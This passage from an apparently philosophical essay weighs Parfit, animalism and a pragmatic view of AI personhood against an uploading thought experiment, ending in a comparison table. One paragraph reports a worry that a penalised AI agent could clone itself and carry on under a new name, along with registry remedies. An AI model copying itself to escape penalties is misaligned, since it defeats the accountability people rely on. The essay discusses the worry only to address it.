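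Parfit thought that questions like "Which one is Ruth?" matter much less than they seem to. He argued that one person can't be identical with two, but what matters in survival need not be one-to-one (Parfit 1993). If Ruth thought of uploading as survival and the technicians started only A, she would have everything she wanted. Starting B as well takes nothing away from A, so her relation to each of them is as good as survival, and it would be strange if two successes added up to a failure. But she can't be identical with both, so she should care about psychological connectedness and continuity, which ordinarily come with identity, rather than identity itself.

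Gustafsson (2018), in *The Unimportance of Being Any Future Person*, argues that this doesn't refute Parfit's target, the platitude that what matters in surviving to a future time is being identical with someone alive then. He offers a repaired argument that does. A more basic worry is that an animalist may reject the starting point, that Ruth survives when only A starts, and think that she dies.

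Parfit holds that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, but his own example makes this hard to accept. A machine copies a man without destroying him. The man will soon die of a heart attack, while his replica will live for another forty years. If the man pinches himself, the replica feels nothing. Most people would think the man's prospects are almost as bad as ordinary death, but Parfit disagrees.

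If he is right, the woman with the particle description no longer needs a rule that decides, yes or no, whether each later configuration is Ruth. She needs a relation that can hold between Ruth and several later beings, and can hold more or less strongly. That changes what she should do about B. If somebody deletes B an hour after starting it while A keeps running, nearly everything in B carries on in A, and the loss is rather like forgetting an hour. Deleting B after twenty years apart would be much more like killing someone, though a rule that only counts persons treats the two deletions alike.

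However, the new relation needs weights for different psychological traits. A copy from a ten-year-old scan might have Ruth's temper but not know her children's names, and Parfit's theory doesn't specify how much the one makes up for the loss of the other. The woman also can't use his argument to determine whether A is a person. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) considers the possibility that being a person is also a matter of degree. He points out that it would then be easier to deny the old principle that people's welfare takes absolute precedence over that of animals.

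### Rights and duties, one at a time

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community attaches to something it can identify, rather than looking for what persons have in common. They think a community can assign some of these rights and duties without the others. Under maritime law, when a ship's owners are out of reach, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay for the harm it did. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, which gave people duties towards it. Nobody had to believe that the ship or the river was conscious. An AI system might similarly have a duty to pay damages but no right to vote.

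This works fairly well for Ruth's estate. A law could divide her savings between A and B, make both liable for her debts and let neither keep her driving licence, without settling which of them is Ruth. Leibo and colleagues worry that an AI agent under a penalty could clone itself and carry on under a new name. They describe two remedies. Registrars could give each agent a permanent identity, so that only the agent that did wrong is penalised, or they could define an agent by its relationships and descent, so that a copy inherits its maker's reputation. Under the second system, B might face extra checks because of a fraud A committed.

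The proposal is less helpful for deciding whom to protect. Leibo and colleagues suggest that regulators should try to reduce conflict between humans, not address the supposed feelings of machines. If A is miserable and no human is bothered by it, that policy gives no reason to help her. They also mention that Aristotle did not count women or slaves as legal persons who could share in the life of the city. If personhood is only what communities confer, it is hard to say what he overlooked. They answer that people can always criticize one set of norms by the standards of another. We can then condemn Aristotle's norms by our own standards, but we still have no explanation of what was wrong with them.

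The woman could still use the method. She could base protection from suffering on whatever rule she finds for feeling, base punishment on Locke's capacities, and let the legislature decide inheritance. She would then have several principled sets of physical states and might not need one for "person".

In the table, "upload" means A running alone after the scan has destroyed Ruth's brain, and "second copy" means B running alongside A. The alien recoils from injury and tends its wounds, and nothing else is known about it.

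| Account | Human | Upload | Second copy | Alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warren's traits** | Person | Person if it is conscious and reasons | Another person, on the same condition | Unknown: wound care doesn't show reasoning |
| **Wiggins's animal kinds** | Person | Not a person | Not a person | Person if its species typically reflects on itself |
| **Continuity without branching** | Same person while the chain holds | Is Ruth | Neither copy is Ruth | Lasts while its own chain holds, if it has one |
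| **Animalism** | Lasts as long as the animal | Not Ruth, perhaps a person | Not Ruth, perhaps another person | Depends on what sort of thing it is |
| **Parfit** | Has what matters in survival | Ruth has what matters | Ruth has it twice over | The same relation would matter, if it has a mental life |
| **Leibo and colleagues** | The usual bundle | Whatever bundle proves useful | Its own bundle, perhaps with shared liability | Whatever bundle proves useful |
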